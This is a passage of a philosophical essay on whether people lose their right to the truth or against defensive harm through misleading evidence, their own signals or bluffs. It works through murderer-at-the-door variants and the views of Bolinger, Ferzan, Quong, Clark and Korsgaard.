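Rivera López and Venezia (2023) reply to van der Vossen in *Against the Evidence-Relative View of Liability to Defensive Harm* (*Criminal Law and Philosophy*). They argue that his attempt to ground evidence-relative liability fails and that liability depends on the facts. But they don't insist that permission always does, and they explore whether it may sometimes depend on the evidence. On their view, then, Maya could have permission to lie while the brother keeps his right. They also say that whether someone may infringe a right against harm depends largely on how stringent the right is.

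Uncertain Rescue itself contains people in this position. When Annie accepts the sure loss, she does what she ought to do, and five innocent people die. If we apply van der Vossen's later steps to the five, Annie did not wrong them, so she breached no duty to them, so they had no right not to be killed. Nobody believes this, including van der Vossen, who calls them non-liable throughout.

He can answer that other things are not equal in their case, because so many other lives are at stake. That is a fair answer, but it makes the case much less useful to him. The case then shows only that someone acting on incomplete evidence may *override* people's rights. For Vince and the brother, he needs a case in which an innocent person *loses* a right because of someone else's evidence.

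Van der Vossen can still reply that Maya's lie saves nobody, so it can't count as overriding the brother's right. He can then ask what room there is for the right if the lie was permissible. This reply depends entirely on the third step, that she could not wrong the brother without doing something she ought not to do. Anyone who thinks that people can wrong each other blamelessly will reject that step. Uncertain Rescue doesn't support it, which leaves him only his charge that mixed views break the link between rights and duties.

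He also appeals to what the victims could say. The five have reason to regret Annie's choice, but they could not legitimately have demanded a different one. The brother is in the same position if he learns everything Maya knew. He might well say, "I'd have done the same." But people also say this about wrongs they forgive. And if someone can have a right without the standing to complain, as Clark (2025) proposes for bluffers in *Mistaken Defense and the Unbundling of Rights*, then even if the brother has no complaint against Maya, he may still have had a right.

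### Losing a right through a rumour

The brother at least came to the door looking like the killer, but someone can seem dangerous to Maya without doing even that. Bolinger describes a dignitary whose extraordinarily reliable source tells her that a man called Alishan is a skilled assassin who intends to kill her. If so, she can survive only by disabling him before he attacks. When Alishan comes over to shake hands, she tasers him. The source was wrong. According to Bolinger, most people think that the dignitary is blameless and that she has seriously wronged Alishan.

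The same can happen with a lie. Suppose a detective whom Maya has every reason to trust warns her that Leo, an old school friend of Sam's, is helping the killer. The detective has mixed him up with someone else. When Leo phones to ask how Sam is, Maya lies that Sam has gone abroad. Under van der Vossen's formula, Leo had already lost his right against this lie, during a conversation he knew nothing about. If the warning spreads among Sam's friends, Leo loses the right against each of them as they hear it, and someone who disliked him could cause this on purpose.

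Bolinger objects that Alishan could have done nothing to avoid this, and that it is the wrong sort of reason for taking away his complaint. On Rivera López and Venezia's wording of the evidence-relative view, a person is liable only if she *acts* in a way that provides the evidence. That might seem to help, but van der Vossen's formula doesn't include this condition. If he added it, he would have to explain why knocking on a door counts as acting in that way and making a phone call doesn't.

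He has two answers to the general worry that faulty evidence can make an innocent person liable. The first is that every alternative is worse, because we would have to either give up the link between rights and duties or accept that Annie should gamble with ninety-five lives. But we would not have to accept the gamble if people can keep rights that Annie is justified in overriding.

His second answer is that better-informed people make the result less bad than it seems. A friend who knows that Leo is harmless has to tell him the truth, and may step in on his behalf. If people usually judge one another correctly, they will mostly respect one another's rights. This is reassuring about isolated mistakes, but much less so about rumours, because a rumour gives the same false evidence to the people who might otherwise have corrected the mistake.

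The formula can also protect the guilty. Van der Vossen imagines a group that murders many people and hides the killings by threatening the families of anyone who would report them. If the group succeeds, its members are not liable. Similarly, a killer disguised as a courier has a right to the truth from Maya for as long as the disguise works. Zimmerman tries to avoid this by holding that a threatener who knows what he is doing is liable even if his victim has no idea. Van der Vossen rejects that as ad hoc, and he has to, because if liability depends on Maya's evidence rather than on the brother's innocence, it can't depend on the killer's guilt either.

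He defends the result by comparing it with the case of a man who murders a woman and then inherits her money under her will. He says people do sometimes gain rights through their own wrongdoing. The example is a poor one, since many legal systems bar murderers from inheriting from their victims.

### The evidence Maya has and the evidence she could get

The formula refers to what a defender is "justified in believing", which could mean justified by the evidence she has or by the evidence she could have had. Van der Vossen raises this in a footnote, where he leans towards the evidence she has actually taken in and says his account doesn't depend on the choice.

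Which evidence counts makes a difference to the brother. Suppose again that he is holding up the pharmacy bag with Sam's name on it and Maya is too frightened to look. If only the evidence she has taken in counts, he loses his right to the truth because she didn't look. If the evidence in front of her counts too, he keeps that right. The first reading has the strange result that Maya can avoid wronging people by being careless about who they are.

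Van der Vossen could say that a belief formed this way isn't justified. In answer to another objection, he notes that people often hold unjustified beliefs for understandable reasons, such as common cognitive biases. A terrified Maya who fixes on the face and ignores the bag would then wrong the brother but have an excuse. That is a good answer when the evidence is in plain view. It is less clear what he should say if she would have to run upstairs and ask Sam to get it.

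Bolinger thinks that neither reading works. If the standard is everything a perfectly careful reasoner would have gathered and concluded, real people could rarely tell in the moment whether they had met it. If the standard is the evidence that the defender happens to have, it will reflect her fears. In several studies Bolinger cites, people looking at pictures mistook harmless objects for threatening ones more often when the person pictured was black. Rights that depended on what nervous people notice would be weakest for those whom others already distrust.

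Jonathan Quong, whose theory of liability van der Vossen criticises, offers an intermediate standard. In an abstract on the Aristotelian Society's *The morality of defensive harm* page, he also rejects purely fact-relative rights and argues that our rights against harm depend on "what we can reasonably demand of others". Zeringue (2020), describing Quong's book *The Morality of Defensive Force*, puts this in terms of the evidence others "can reasonably be expected to possess". The brother can reasonably demand that Maya glance at the bag, but he can hardly demand that she know about a relative nobody has mentioned.

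Quong wouldn't necessarily side with van der Vossen about the brother. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thinks that careful drivers don't violate the rights of the people they endanger, but that the resident treats the innocent twin as if he lacked a right he actually has. We can draw the same distinction for speech. If Maya tells a stranger the wrong train time because her timetable is out of date, and he misses the train, she has wronged nobody. Her lie to the brother is different, because she could justify it only by assuming that he had no right to the truth.

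## The view that people answer for appearing dangerous

The claim that Leo can lose his right to the truth because of misleading evidence would be easier to accept if he had created that evidence himself. Bolinger builds a middle position on this idea by comparing Alishan, whom a reliable source mistook for an assassin, with a man called Alex.

Dahlia is walking home alone at night when she notices Alex, an imposing man, following her in the shadows. He stops when she stops and keeps following when she walks faster. When she turns down an alley, he rushes at her. She believes he is about to assault her and tasers him when he is an arm's length away, but he only meant to scare her.

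Neither Alishan nor Alex was going to hurt anybody, and the dignitary who tasered Alishan may well have had better evidence than Dahlia did. Yet most people think that the dignitary seriously wronged Alishan and that Dahlia did not wrong Alex at all. Bolinger counts McMahan, Frowe, Ferzan and Quong among those who agree that people like Alex are not wronged.

Alishan's case is easy to explain. Deliberately harming someone wrongs him unless he has made himself liable to the harm, and Alishan only offered his hand. Many writers add that the dignitary knowingly took a risk, since even a very good source can be wrong, and that she owes him an apology and compensation because she was mistaken.

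But Dahlia gambled too, so by the same reasoning Alex should keep his right. On the standard accounts, a person is liable only to harm that is necessary to stop a threat he is responsible for, and proportionate to that threat. Alex posed no threat, so using the taser on him was neither necessary nor proportionate. Some theorists handle such cases by adding a short clause to their account of liability. Quong's clause, in a footnote, adds people who are responsible for making others reasonably believe that they are about to violate someone's rights. McMahan's clause covers anyone who "bears full responsibility for appearing to pose a threat of wrongful harm", and under it a person who strikes him by mistake does not become liable to a counterattack. So Quong's clause takes away Alex's right, while McMahan's, as worded, takes away only a justification for hitting back.

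Bolinger objects that these clauses come with very little argument for why someone should lose his protection against serious physical harm by causing a false belief. The clauses also leave the brother's position unclear. In one sense he did cause Maya's mistake, since she would not have made it if he had stayed at home, but the question is whether he was *responsible* for it.

### Unfair shares of risk

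Bolinger assumes that rights depend on the facts, and asks how a mistaken defender could still violate no one's rights. Bolinger answers by considering a whole community rather than a single encounter between two people.

People who live close together and fear attack can err by failing to defend themselves against a real attacker or by hurting someone harmless. If everyone decides alone how to balance these risks, people who care less about hurting the harmless will strike sooner, and attackers will hurt them less than people who hesitate out of respect for others' rights. Everyone then has an incentive to become a little quicker to use force. Defenders are also more suspicious of some groups than of others, so they will more often hurt harmless members of those groups.

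Nobody can fix this alone, but a community can improve it by sharing a rule about when to assume that someone is dangerous. Bolinger gives two reasons why people owe this to each other. People whose uncoordinated behaviour puts others at unfair risk must act together to reduce that risk, and a state must secure its citizens' rights. On either argument, people have a duty to bear some of the burdens of a fairer system, and nobody has a right to be spared the burdens of his own duty. So someone who breaks the shared rule has no grounds for complaint if a person following it hurts him by mistake.

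In the brother's case, it seemed strained to say that anyone who looks like a killer must put up with caution from the people a killer is hunting. Bolinger's argument explains where such a duty could come from, but limits it to what a fair rule could require of people.

Lies to strangers follow a similar pattern at lower stakes. A householder keeps his guests safer by lying to every caller whose looks he dislikes than by giving callers the benefit of the doubt. Callers who look suspicious to people are therefore told most of the lies, and they may never learn how often, because a good lie goes unnoticed.

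A rule allowing defence whenever it is probably necessary would not solve the problem, because it would leave people like Alishan with no way to stay safe. Bolinger wants a rule that defenders can apply in the moment, that well-meaning people can foresee and follow, and that shares the remaining risk fairly. A mistake that follows the probabilities is *rational*, but it is *reasonable* in Bolinger's sense only if it also falls under such a rule.

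### The Assumptive Signals rule

Under Bolinger's rule, a defender may use force against someone who really is liable to it, whatever the best theory of real threats is. She may also use force against someone who has *acted* in a way that gives her evidence that he is liable, if she has made a reasonable effort to get better evidence and has nothing that undermines it. The evidence must be an *assumptive signal*, a type of behaviour that the community recognises as a sign of aggression. Examples include aiming a weapon at someone, following a lone woman at night, and wearing a ski mask to a bank.

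People can send a signal without meaning to. In Bolinger's example, a shopper at Target, an American chain store, happens to wear a red polo shirt and khakis, as the staff do. Other customers will ask him for help unless he is also carrying bags from several other shops. The pharmacy bag with Sam's name on it would counter the brother's signal in the same way. A signal also stops being informative if harmless people send it often enough.

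Since so much depends on these signals, Bolinger puts strict limits on them:

- The defender must have no way of getting better evidence at a reasonable cost, given the stakes. Otherwise she makes someone else run a risk to save herself a small hassle.
- It must be public knowledge in the community that behaving this way costs people their protection.
- Everyone must typically be able to avoid the behaviour without undue burden.

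Whether a burden is undue depends on more than effort. Wearing a suit instead of a hoodie is easy, but Bolinger argues that nobody can demand it, because hoodies, like Black English Vernacular, belong to a working-class Black culture that people are entitled to keep. This entitlement doesn't cover ways of life that involve violating other people's rights, such as membership in the Ku Klux Klan.

The word "typically" has some harsh results. Suppose a villain threatens to kill a man's family unless he behaves like an attacker. The man can't reasonably avoid behaving that way, but people typically can, so he bears at least part of the responsibility if a frightened defender hurts him. Bolinger accepts this because defenders can't see other people's private reasons, so a rule with exceptions for those reasons would not help them. The man's innocence still affects whether he may fight back. Bolinger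 therefore calls people in his position "vulnerable" instead of "liable", since many philosophers take "liable" to imply that a person may not resist.

### The parking garage and the cash machine

Two of Bolinger's cases are closer to everyday life. In the first, Dodge is walking to her car one evening, alone in a parking garage, when she notices a man called Aston behind her. She knows that strangers are most likely to assault women in places like this. He follows her to the corner where she has parked, and speeds up towards her as she stops to find her keys. She tasers him. Aston was taking the quickest way to his own car, which was just past hers.

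According to Bolinger, Dodge did not wrong Aston, even though Aston never meant to frighten her. It is reasonable to expect a man to know that following a lone woman through a garage is threatening, and Aston could have slowed down, waited, or taken another route. He doesn't have to stay out of garages or bring a friend.

Many people will find this harder to accept than the verdict on Alex, since Aston may only have been trying to remember where he had parked. But if he keeps his full claim against Dodge, she must either let him reach her or risk seriously wronging him, and he was the one who could most easily have prevented that situation.

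In the other case, Dollars is withdrawing money from a machine in a motel lobby at night. She knows that muggings in the area happen mostly at cash machines and that Black men commit most of them. Avon, a Black man, rushes across the street and into the lobby to get out of the rain, then reaches into his coat for what looks to her like a handgun. She tasers him, but the object is his wallet.

Bolinger finds no signal that Avon could fairly have avoided. If the signal is being a Black man who approaches a cash machine in this neighbourhood, he would have to stay away from cash machines, since nobody can demand that he seem less Black. He can't avoid reaching into his pocket either, because he needs his card. So Dollars made a rational mistake at best, and she wronged him. Elsewhere, Bolinger doubts that demographic statistics justify much extra suspicion. She adds here that such statistics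 often result from earlier injustice, so using them to demand more care from Avon would burden him with that injustice again.

Dollars might reply that the signal was pulling out something that looked like a gun, which is easy to avoid. But Avon pulled out a wallet. Given the racial bias in such mistakes, the rule can protect him only if it depends on what he did, not on what a frightened person thought he was doing.

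An earlier paper by Bolinger, *Reasonable Mistakes and Regulative Norms* (2017), surveys data on racial bias in the United States and concludes that a simple evidence-based rule is unjust there. Bolinger would prefer to modify the rule, but thinks that if this proves impossible, the only just alternative is a strict rule that permits no mistakes. Under that rule, even Dahlia would have to answer for her mistake.

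### The prankster and the brother

The prankster and the brother look alike to Maya when she answers, so none of this changes her position at that moment, but it does change what each of them can say to her afterwards. Most people would want to treat the two differently. Yet both keep their right to the truth if liability depends only on whether the man would really have hurt someone, and both lose it if liability depends on Maya's evidence.

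The prankster disguised himself as a man who has sworn to kill Sam, and then knocked on the door of the house where Sam was hiding. Anyone would know how frightening that is, and he could have avoided it by staying at home. On Bolinger's account, if Maya had no easy way to find out more, her lie does not wrong him. If she tells him that Sam is at the station and he takes a taxi there to carry on the joke, he can't ask her for the fare.

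The brother has knocked and asked a question, as any visitor might. The only unusual thing about him is his face, which he can't help. Because he has sent no signal of danger, Maya's lie wronged him even though it was rational, and she owes him the correction and the apology.

Bolinger's rule also handles the killer disguised as a courier better than van der Vossen's formula does. He gives no sign of what he intends, but he is about to kill Sam, so he has no right that his disguise could protect.

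The harder cases involve a brother who is harmless but careless. Suppose he is so worried about the medicine that he hammers on the door at midnight, shouting at Sam to come out. That could well be an avoidable signal, which would put him in Aston's position. Or suppose Sam has told him about the resemblance, and he still turns up unannounced because he can't be bothered to phone. He has been more thoughtless than Aston, but it is hard to find a public signal in what he does. No convention requires people who look like criminals to phone ahead, and everybody else on the street knocks unannounced. So Bolinger's rule seems to protect the brother who ignored a warning and not the one who panicked. If blame is what matters, it should do the reverse.

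### Ferzan on bluffs

In *The Bluff*, Ferzan (2017) argues that someone who culpably makes another person believe that he has given up or forfeited one of his own rights really does lose it. On her view, an insincere promise counts as a promise, and insincere consent counts as consent. An insincere threat therefore takes away the bluffer's rights "to the same extent as a real threat would".

A legal case that Ferzan quotes shows why this view is attractive. In 1862, a New Jersey court considered a father who lets his son have household furniture without revealing that it is not a gift. The son can then honestly present the furniture as his own and borrow money against it. The court held that the father should not be able to take it back from the creditors by announcing his secret intention. The prankster is rather like that father, because he wants Maya to treat him as a killer while the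 joke lasts and as a harmless visitor once it goes wrong.

This principle is about rights in general, so it applies directly to lies, without an argument from self-defence. If the real killer has lost his right to the truth about Sam, so has the prankster, but if Kant is right that the killer never had such a right, the prankster had none to lose. Ferzan points out that even forfeiture doesn't settle whether harming the bluffer is permissible all things considered. Someone who thinks that every lie is wrong in general can therefore accept everything she says about the prankster and still tell Maya not to lie.

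Ferzan's bluffer, Ike, forfeits his right only towards people who believe his threat is real because of something he did. If Sam looks out of the window and recognises the prankster as a colleague, Sam can't use the make-up as an excuse for lying to him, and neither can Maya once Sam has told her. Nobody can forfeit another person's right. Ferzan notes that if A tricks B into believing that C has consented to something, B has a claim only against A. By the same reasoning, a person who spreads a false rumour about Leo has to answer for it, and Leo forfeits nothing.

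Bolinger explains that on Ferzan's account, a person loses the right only if they are at least aware of the risk of misleading others and dismiss it. The brother who hammers on the door in a panic isn't thinking about how he seems, so he keeps his right. The brother who knew about the resemblance and didn't bother to phone may well lose his. Ferzan's account fits our sense of who is to blame much better than the signals rule does.

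Bolinger's rule has the advantage when a person has been tricked into looking dangerous. The woman in McMahan's psychology experiment case is not culpable, so on Ferzan's view the man who kills her violates her right. Bolinger can say that he did not wrong her, because aiming a gun at someone is a public and avoidable signal, though this is hard on her. The choice is easier for a lie, because the person who was tricked can get an apology and his taxi fare without anyone condemning Maya. Ferzan's gentler, blame-based test therefore seems better for speech. If an innocent person wrongly loses the right not to be lied to, he loses an afternoon, and if someone wrongly keeps that right, the speaker loses very little.

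### Keeping the right and losing its benefits

Philosophers usually assume that a person has both a right and its benefits, or neither. Clark proposes instead that a bluffer keeps the right and loses only the benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four benefits that the bluffer forfeits: grounds for complaint, compensation, permission to fight back, and a claim to other people's help.

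Applied to speech, this means that Maya's lie goes against a right that the prankster still has but cannot invoke. He may not complain, ask for his fare or trick her in return, and a neighbour who recognises him has no duty to call out the truth. The view is appealing partly because it lets the theory of liability stay simple. Harming the bluffer was unnecessary, and people aren't normally liable to unnecessary harm, so the theory needs no special clause like Quong's.

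The right to the truth may still make a small difference in cases of doubt, though van der Vossen would surely call it useless. Suppose Maya thinks that the man is either the killer or a prankster, and that openly refusing to answer would protect Sam as well as a lie would. If the prankster still has a right to the truth, that gives her a reason to refuse rather than lie. If he has lost it, she has no such reason for his sake, unless a needless lie wrongs even the killer.

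The bluffer may also lose too much. *Losing the Right to Assert You've Been Wronged* (2020), a study of legal rules that stop people from asserting their rights after misleading others, questions whether a person should ever lose only the ability to complain. The loss may be out of proportion both to what the person did and to how far anyone relied on it. The study predates Clark's paper, but this worry applies to the doorstep case. Even if the prankster has no complaint about Maya's lie that Sam is out, he may still have one if she falsely tells him that his mother has just died. Clark needs some limit here, and so do Ferzan and Bolinger. A right to complain can at least be divided by subject, so that the prankster loses it only for lies that would have been a proportionate response to the killer.

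### Can a question be a signal?

Maya's excuse depends on the prankster's make-up. Without it he would just be a man asking whether Sam is in, as a postman or a friend might. The argument so far has relied on what people do besides asking questions. It is much less clear that someone could lose the right to a truthful answer just by asking a question. This matters most to those who have only the words to go on, as AI systems often do.

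Most questions would fail Bolinger's test for several reasons. Harmless people ask where someone is all the time, so asking is almost no evidence of intent. They also can't easily avoid asking. Aston could have waited for Dodge to drive away, but a man who needs to find his missing brother has to ask somebody. And when a question is the only evidence, better evidence is often easy to get. Dahlia had no time to ask Alex what he was doing, but Maya can ask through a locked door, "Why do you want to know?"

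Some words could make a speaker answerable for appearing dangerous. "Where is Sam? I'm going to kill him" contains a plain threat, and nobody needs to make that threat in order to find Sam. A man who says it as a joke is in the same position as the prankster. But the threat would make him answerable even if he hadn't asked where Sam was.

The most promising candidates are questions that harmless people rarely ask, such as a stranger asking when Sam leaves for work, whether he walks alone, and whether the back door locks. Context can also strengthen the signal. Bolinger's example is a siren in parts of the American Midwest, which signals a test of the tornado alarm on a Tuesday morning and a tornado at any other time. Similarly, the question about the back door suggests more danger when it comes from a stranger a week after someone has threatened Sam than when it comes from a locksmith.

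Even here the stranger may be innocent, perhaps a worried friend or a security consultant whom Sam has hired. They could avoid suspicion by saying why they are asking, which is hardly a burden. So a community could perhaps adopt the convention that people must give their reasons when they ask questions like these, and that anyone who doesn't has no legitimate complaint if they are lied to.

That convention would be unfair to people who have a good reason to keep their business private, such as a doctor who can't reveal that Sam is a patient. It would also be nearly useless against killers. Bolinger requires signals to be acts that aggressors have their own reasons to perform, because aggressors won't announce themselves. A man who wants to attack a woman in an alley has to get close to her, even if that looks threatening. But a man who wants to find Sam can avoid suspicion by claiming to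 be a friend bringing medicine. The people lied to because they forgot to explain themselves would mostly be harmless.

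## The sincere inquirer who would do wrong by mistake

The officer would comply with any convention that required people to explain their questions. He tells Maya who he is, says that Sam is about to murder someone, and asks where Sam is. He is sincere, but he is wrong about Sam, and a truthful answer would get Sam shot.

On the fact-relative view, the brother kept his right to the truth because he threatened nobody. The officer is a threat but is not guilty of anything, so his case shows whether a person forfeits that right by being dangerous or by being guilty.

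Philosophers of self-defence have argued about people like the officer through the story of the innocent twin, where the resident with the knife is in the officer's position. If the twin can save himself only by killing the resident, has the resident lost his right not to be killed? Anyone who thinks so will surely also think that the officer has lost his right to a true answer, which is a much smaller loss. But if the resident keeps his right, we still have to decide whether the officer has lost his.

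### Five accounts of a reasonable mistake

Ferzan defends the *culpability account*, on which a person is liable only if he is blameworthy for the threat he poses, or open to some similar moral criticism. Usually that means he intends or foresees the harm, or is reckless or negligent, and has no excuse. None of this is true of the officer, so he keeps his right to the truth.

Many people reject this account because they feel sure that the resident is liable. Christie (2022), in *Mortal Mistakes*, suggests that the story misleads them. The resident has heard that a killer who attacks on sight is nearby, yet he opens the door to a stranger and lunges before the man has shown a weapon. We are told that he is blameless, but he seems rash, and we may be judging him for that. The officer's story has the same weakness, because a policeman who shoots someone without calling on him to surrender sounds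 reckless, however good his file is. To keep him blameless we have to add a detail, such as a reliable source's warning that Sam will set off a bomb as soon as anyone challenges him.

Thomson's *causal account* gives the opposite result. *In defense of no one* (Bowen, 2025) quotes her as saying that attackers lack rights because "they will otherwise violate your rights that they not kill you". On this account, the officer will violate Sam's right to life unless someone stops him, and his good reasons make no difference. Critics object that the account also covers a person whom the wind blows down a well onto someone at the bottom, and that by the same reasoning a falling stone could violate rights. But the officer will pull the trigger deliberately, so the account can apply to him without its most doubtful claim, that someone can violate rights without acting.

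McMahan and the philosopher Michael Otsuka defend the *responsibility account*, on which a person can be liable without being to blame. Otsuka asks whether the person is of sound mind, in control of his actions, and aware that they are dangerous. The officer meets all three conditions. He knows that he is about to shoot a man and that good evidence is sometimes wrong. He is taking a moral gamble, and if it goes badly, it is fairer for him to bear the harm than for Sam, who took no gamble.

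This account does not apply to some people who are just as dangerous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a terrorist who secretly rigs someone's phone so that the owner's next call will set off a bomb. McMahan thinks the caller is not liable, because he has no reason to suspect anything. So if a courier asks Maya for Sam, not knowing that his parcel will explode when Sam opens it, the courier keeps his right to the truth. The officer loses that right, although a true answer would lead to Sam's death in both cases.

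Philosophers disagree about how much a blameless person can lose. Otsuka thinks the resident loses even his right not to be killed. Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, calls this draconian and proposes that liability should vary with responsibility. On his view the resident is liable to serious harm but not to death, and if a painful pinch would stop him, he is liable only to the pinch. A lie about where Sam is seems much closer to a pinch than to killing, so the officer should be liable to it even on this more restrictive view.

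On Quong's *moral status account*, a person is liable when his act is permissible on his evidence only on the assumption that someone else lacks a right, and the other person actually has that right. If the officer had no evidence that Sam was a murderer and the rest of the story stayed the same, shooting Sam would be murder. The officer's permission therefore depended on Sam's having lost his right to life, and Sam had not lost it. As Christie reads the account, liability depends on what the officer's evidence supports, not on his private thoughts.

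Quong supports this with a case very like the officer's. Someone has convincingly tricked soldiers into attacking civilians they believe are terrorists, and a peacekeeping force knows about the mistake. Quong finds it obvious that the peacekeepers should stop the soldiers, even if they must kill significantly more soldiers than they save civilians. Christie doubts that this shows that the soldiers are liable, because many people think harming civilians is worse than harming soldiers anyway, and peacekeepers usually have explicit orders to protect civilians.

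Strawser holds that a person is liable only if he violates the norms set by his own evidence. According to the summary of his book *Bounds of Defense*, people are morally responsible only for "what we could possibly know is wrong based on the evidence before us". The officer could not have known, so on this view he isn't liable. Van der Vossen's view is also called evidence-relative, but it relies on Maya's evidence, so it implies that the officer is liable.

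Strawser says that his is not a simple culpability account. The two would differ if the officer had read his excellent file but didn't care what was in it, and wanted to shoot Sam over an old quarrel. He would obviously be culpable, but he would not be acting against his evidence, so Strawser's test, read literally, seems to imply that he forfeits no rights.

The table shows whether each of the four men is liable to defensive harm.

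| Account | (a) Killer | (b) Brother | (c) Officer | (d) Prankster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability (Ferzan) | Yes | No | No | Yes, by her principle about bluffs |
| Causal (Thomson) | Yes | No | Yes | No, since he will kill nobody |
| Responsibility (McMahan, Otsuka) | Yes | No | Yes | Only with an added clause |
| Moral status (Quong) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Own evidence (Strawser) | Yes | No | No | Unclear: he breaks the norms, but there is no threat to avert |

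Quong's account covers the prankster because people have a right not to be threatened in this way, and the prankster treats Maya as if she had no such right.

### When the evidence requires the mistake

The idea of a moral gamble works best for people who could have stayed out of the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports an objection, from Tadros and from earlier work by Christie, about people who could not. Suppose that the twin's brother is a notorious child-killer, and that the frightened homeowner has a child in the house. On her evidence she isn't merely permitted to use force, because parents are required to protect their children from murderers. It seems unfair that she should forfeit her rights by doing what she had every reason to think was her duty. (Quong disagrees.)

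The officer is in the same position. His job is to protect people, and as far as he could tell, going home would mean leaving someone to die.

Ferzan raises the related objection that a frightened defender gambles either way, since holding back risks her own life. Bazargan replies that risking your own life is different from shifting the risk onto a possibly innocent person for your own benefit. That is a fair reply about the resident, but it doesn't work for the officer or the parent. The officer isn't trying to save himself, and he risks someone else's life whichever choice he makes.

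Bazargan's other argument is more useful here, and starts from a case much like that of the damaged dock. An injured walker, bleeding badly, breaks into an empty cabin to bandage her wounds and phone for help. She does what she should, but she still has to pay for the window and the bandages. So a person can act as morality requires and still lose something by it.

An opponent could object that someone who must pay afterwards may not always be stopped beforehand, since the owner may not keep the walker out. Bazargan answers that the owner may not keep her out because she would die, and there is a real reason to save her life. There is no such reason to let the officer shoot Sam.

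The parent's case is most persuasive when the loss is as large as a life. It would be terrible to tell a mother that she may be killed for trying to protect her child, but it is not at all terrible to tell the officer that he had no claim to a true answer because it would have made him kill an innocent man.

The dispute over liability is also less urgent for Maya because she is considering a lie, not force. If the twin kills the resident, one person dies so that another may live. A lesser-evil justification normally needs a larger gain, so most defenders of the twin rely on the resident's being liable. But Maya is weighing Sam's life against a true answer, and his life is easily enough to override the officer's right, even if the officer keeps it. All five accounts therefore leave room for her to lie, so we can't use our confidence that she may do so to decide which account is correct.

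The accounts differ about whether Maya wrongs the officer. One clue is what she would owe him the next day. If she had sent the brother to the station, she should offer him his taxi fare, but if she had sent the officer there, hardly anyone would think she owed the police money for petrol. The officer would probably thank her, too. Brownlee (2020), in *Acting Defensively for the Sake of Our Attacker*, argues that we have a moral duty, which other considerations can outweigh, to stop an unjustified attacker for his own sake if we can do it without disabling him. The duty holds however culpable he is, and its point is to keep him from doing something horrific. Maya's lie would protect the officer in this way. His thanks would not settle the matter, but together with the apparent lack of any debt to the police, they count in favour of the accounts on which he had no right to a true answer.

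### Clark's criticism of Quong

Among the accounts on which the officer is liable, Quong's explains in the most detail why a blameless person should lose anything. Clark's paper *"As If"*, published in the journal Free & Equal in July 2026, challenges that explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia summarises three of Clark's arguments.

First, Quong's account covers only mistakes about people's rights, but mistakes about whether anyone is in danger seem to matter too. Suppose a second officer has good evidence that Maya's house is empty and is about to blow up a suspicious package against its wall, but Sam is inside. The officer doesn't know that Sam is there, so he isn't assuming that Sam has lost a right. On Quong's account he therefore isn't liable, although he is about to kill the same innocent man through an equally reasonable mistake.

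Second, the account leaves out people who wrongly think they have a lesser-evil justification. A third officer is about to divert a runaway lorry into the house. He knows that Sam is inside and has done nothing, but misleading evidence has led him to believe that the lorry will otherwise kill five people. He accepts that Sam has a right to life and believes he is overriding it, so on this account he isn't liable either.

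It would be strange if Maya wronged the second and third officers by lying to them but did not wrong the first, since the three cases are the same from Sam's side. Christie found a similar oddity in Quong's treatment of the resident. Quong accepts that the resident would not be liable if his misleading evidence had indicated that the twin had been drugged by a third party and so was not responsible for the attack.

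Clark's third argument is that the most plausible reading of treating people "as if" they lacked rights supports Thomson's causal account. The reasoning might be that if this just means doing to someone what his rights forbid, then all three officers do it to Sam, whatever they think of him.

### Constant's formula

Constant reached a similar position without any theory of liability. If no man has a right to a truth that injures others, the officer has no right to hear where Sam is, and neither his innocence nor the courier's is relevant. The officer hasn't *forfeited* anything, since he never had a right to this truth. He does have a right to other truths, so Maya may not use the occasion to cheat him over the worthless car.

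The brother keeps his right on this formula, because the truth would help Sam, and so does the prankster, because it would hurt nobody.

The formula is too broad, though. If Sam really were about to murder someone, a true answer would injure him as well, and Maya could hardly use that as her reason for lying to the police. When a landlord asks an applicant's previous landlord whether she paid her rent, the true answer may lose her the flat. Constant needs to mean truths that lead to someone being *wrongfully* injured. The formula then looks much like Thomson's test, applied to answers instead of attacks.

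The revised formula creates a difficulty that doesn't arise with the killer, because the officer could accept all of it. He believes that a true answer would save a life and that a lie would lead to a death. He agrees with Maya about the principle but disagrees with her about Sam.

In the story, Maya knows that Sam is innocent. Real people who hide their friends often feel just as certain, and some of them are wrong. A careful officer's belief that Sam is a murderer is evidence that he may be one, whereas the killer's intention to kill Sam is no evidence that Sam is dangerous. So Maya should want better grounds for lying to a sincere inquirer like the officer than for lying to the killer. "I've known him for years" might not be enough. But if Sam has been in her house all week with no phone, and the officer's source says he was across town yesterday buying explosives, she has the kind of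 evidence she needs.

### Korsgaard and the open inquirer

The best-known Kantian defence of lying to the murderer depends on how he asks his question. Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, begins with Kant's Formula of Universal Law, which forbids acting on a principle that we could not will everyone to follow. She reads this as a test of whether a method would still work if everybody used it. Borrowing money on a false promise fails because nobody would believe such promises if everyone made them.

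Lying to the murderer passes the universal law test because a murderer who makes enquiries door to door must suppose that people don't know what he is. Even if everyone always lied to murderers, he would believe Maya, because he thinks she doesn't realise she is talking to one. Korsgaard says that his own deception has placed him in "a morally unprotected position". He need not tell an outright falsehood, since Korsgaard is prepared to count it as deception if he simply asks for Sam and relies on people's assumption that he has some ordinary reason.

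The officer hides nothing. In a footnote, Korsgaard considers a murderer who announces his purpose, and says the only recourse is to refuse to answer, unless he extorts an answer by force. If this argument rules out lying to an honest murderer, it must also rule out lying to an honest officer.

The argument extends to the officer only while he takes Maya for a stranger. He too is ignorant of the situation he is in. He doesn't know that he is hunting an innocent man, so a universal practice of lying to officers who make this mistake might not put him on his guard. But he would know that people lie to protect friends they believe to be innocent. If he had any idea that Maya was Sam's friend, he would ignore her denial, as the police presumably often do.

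Korsgaard's second argument uses Kant's Formula of Humanity, which requires us to treat people as ends and never merely as means. A lie treats the hearer's reason as a tool, so by this standard every lie is wrong. But the murderer is trying to use Maya's honesty as his tool, so she may resist him by lying, just as people may resist force with force. Korsgaard says this right comes from his methods, not his purposes. She counts it as an advantage that her argument doesn't permit us to lie to people just because we think they are up to something bad.

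Oddly, this means Maya could lie to the officer if he came to the door disguised as a florist, but not if he comes in uniform and tells her the truth, although Sam is in exactly the same danger. Korsgaard accepts a similar result for a philanthropist who poses as a survey-taker to find deserving people. Lying to him for money is permissible on her argument, although she sees nothing to recommend it and thinks it better to tell him that his trick is obvious. If the officer threatened to arrest Maya unless she answered, the exception for extorted answers might apply, depending on whether a lawful threat counts as force.

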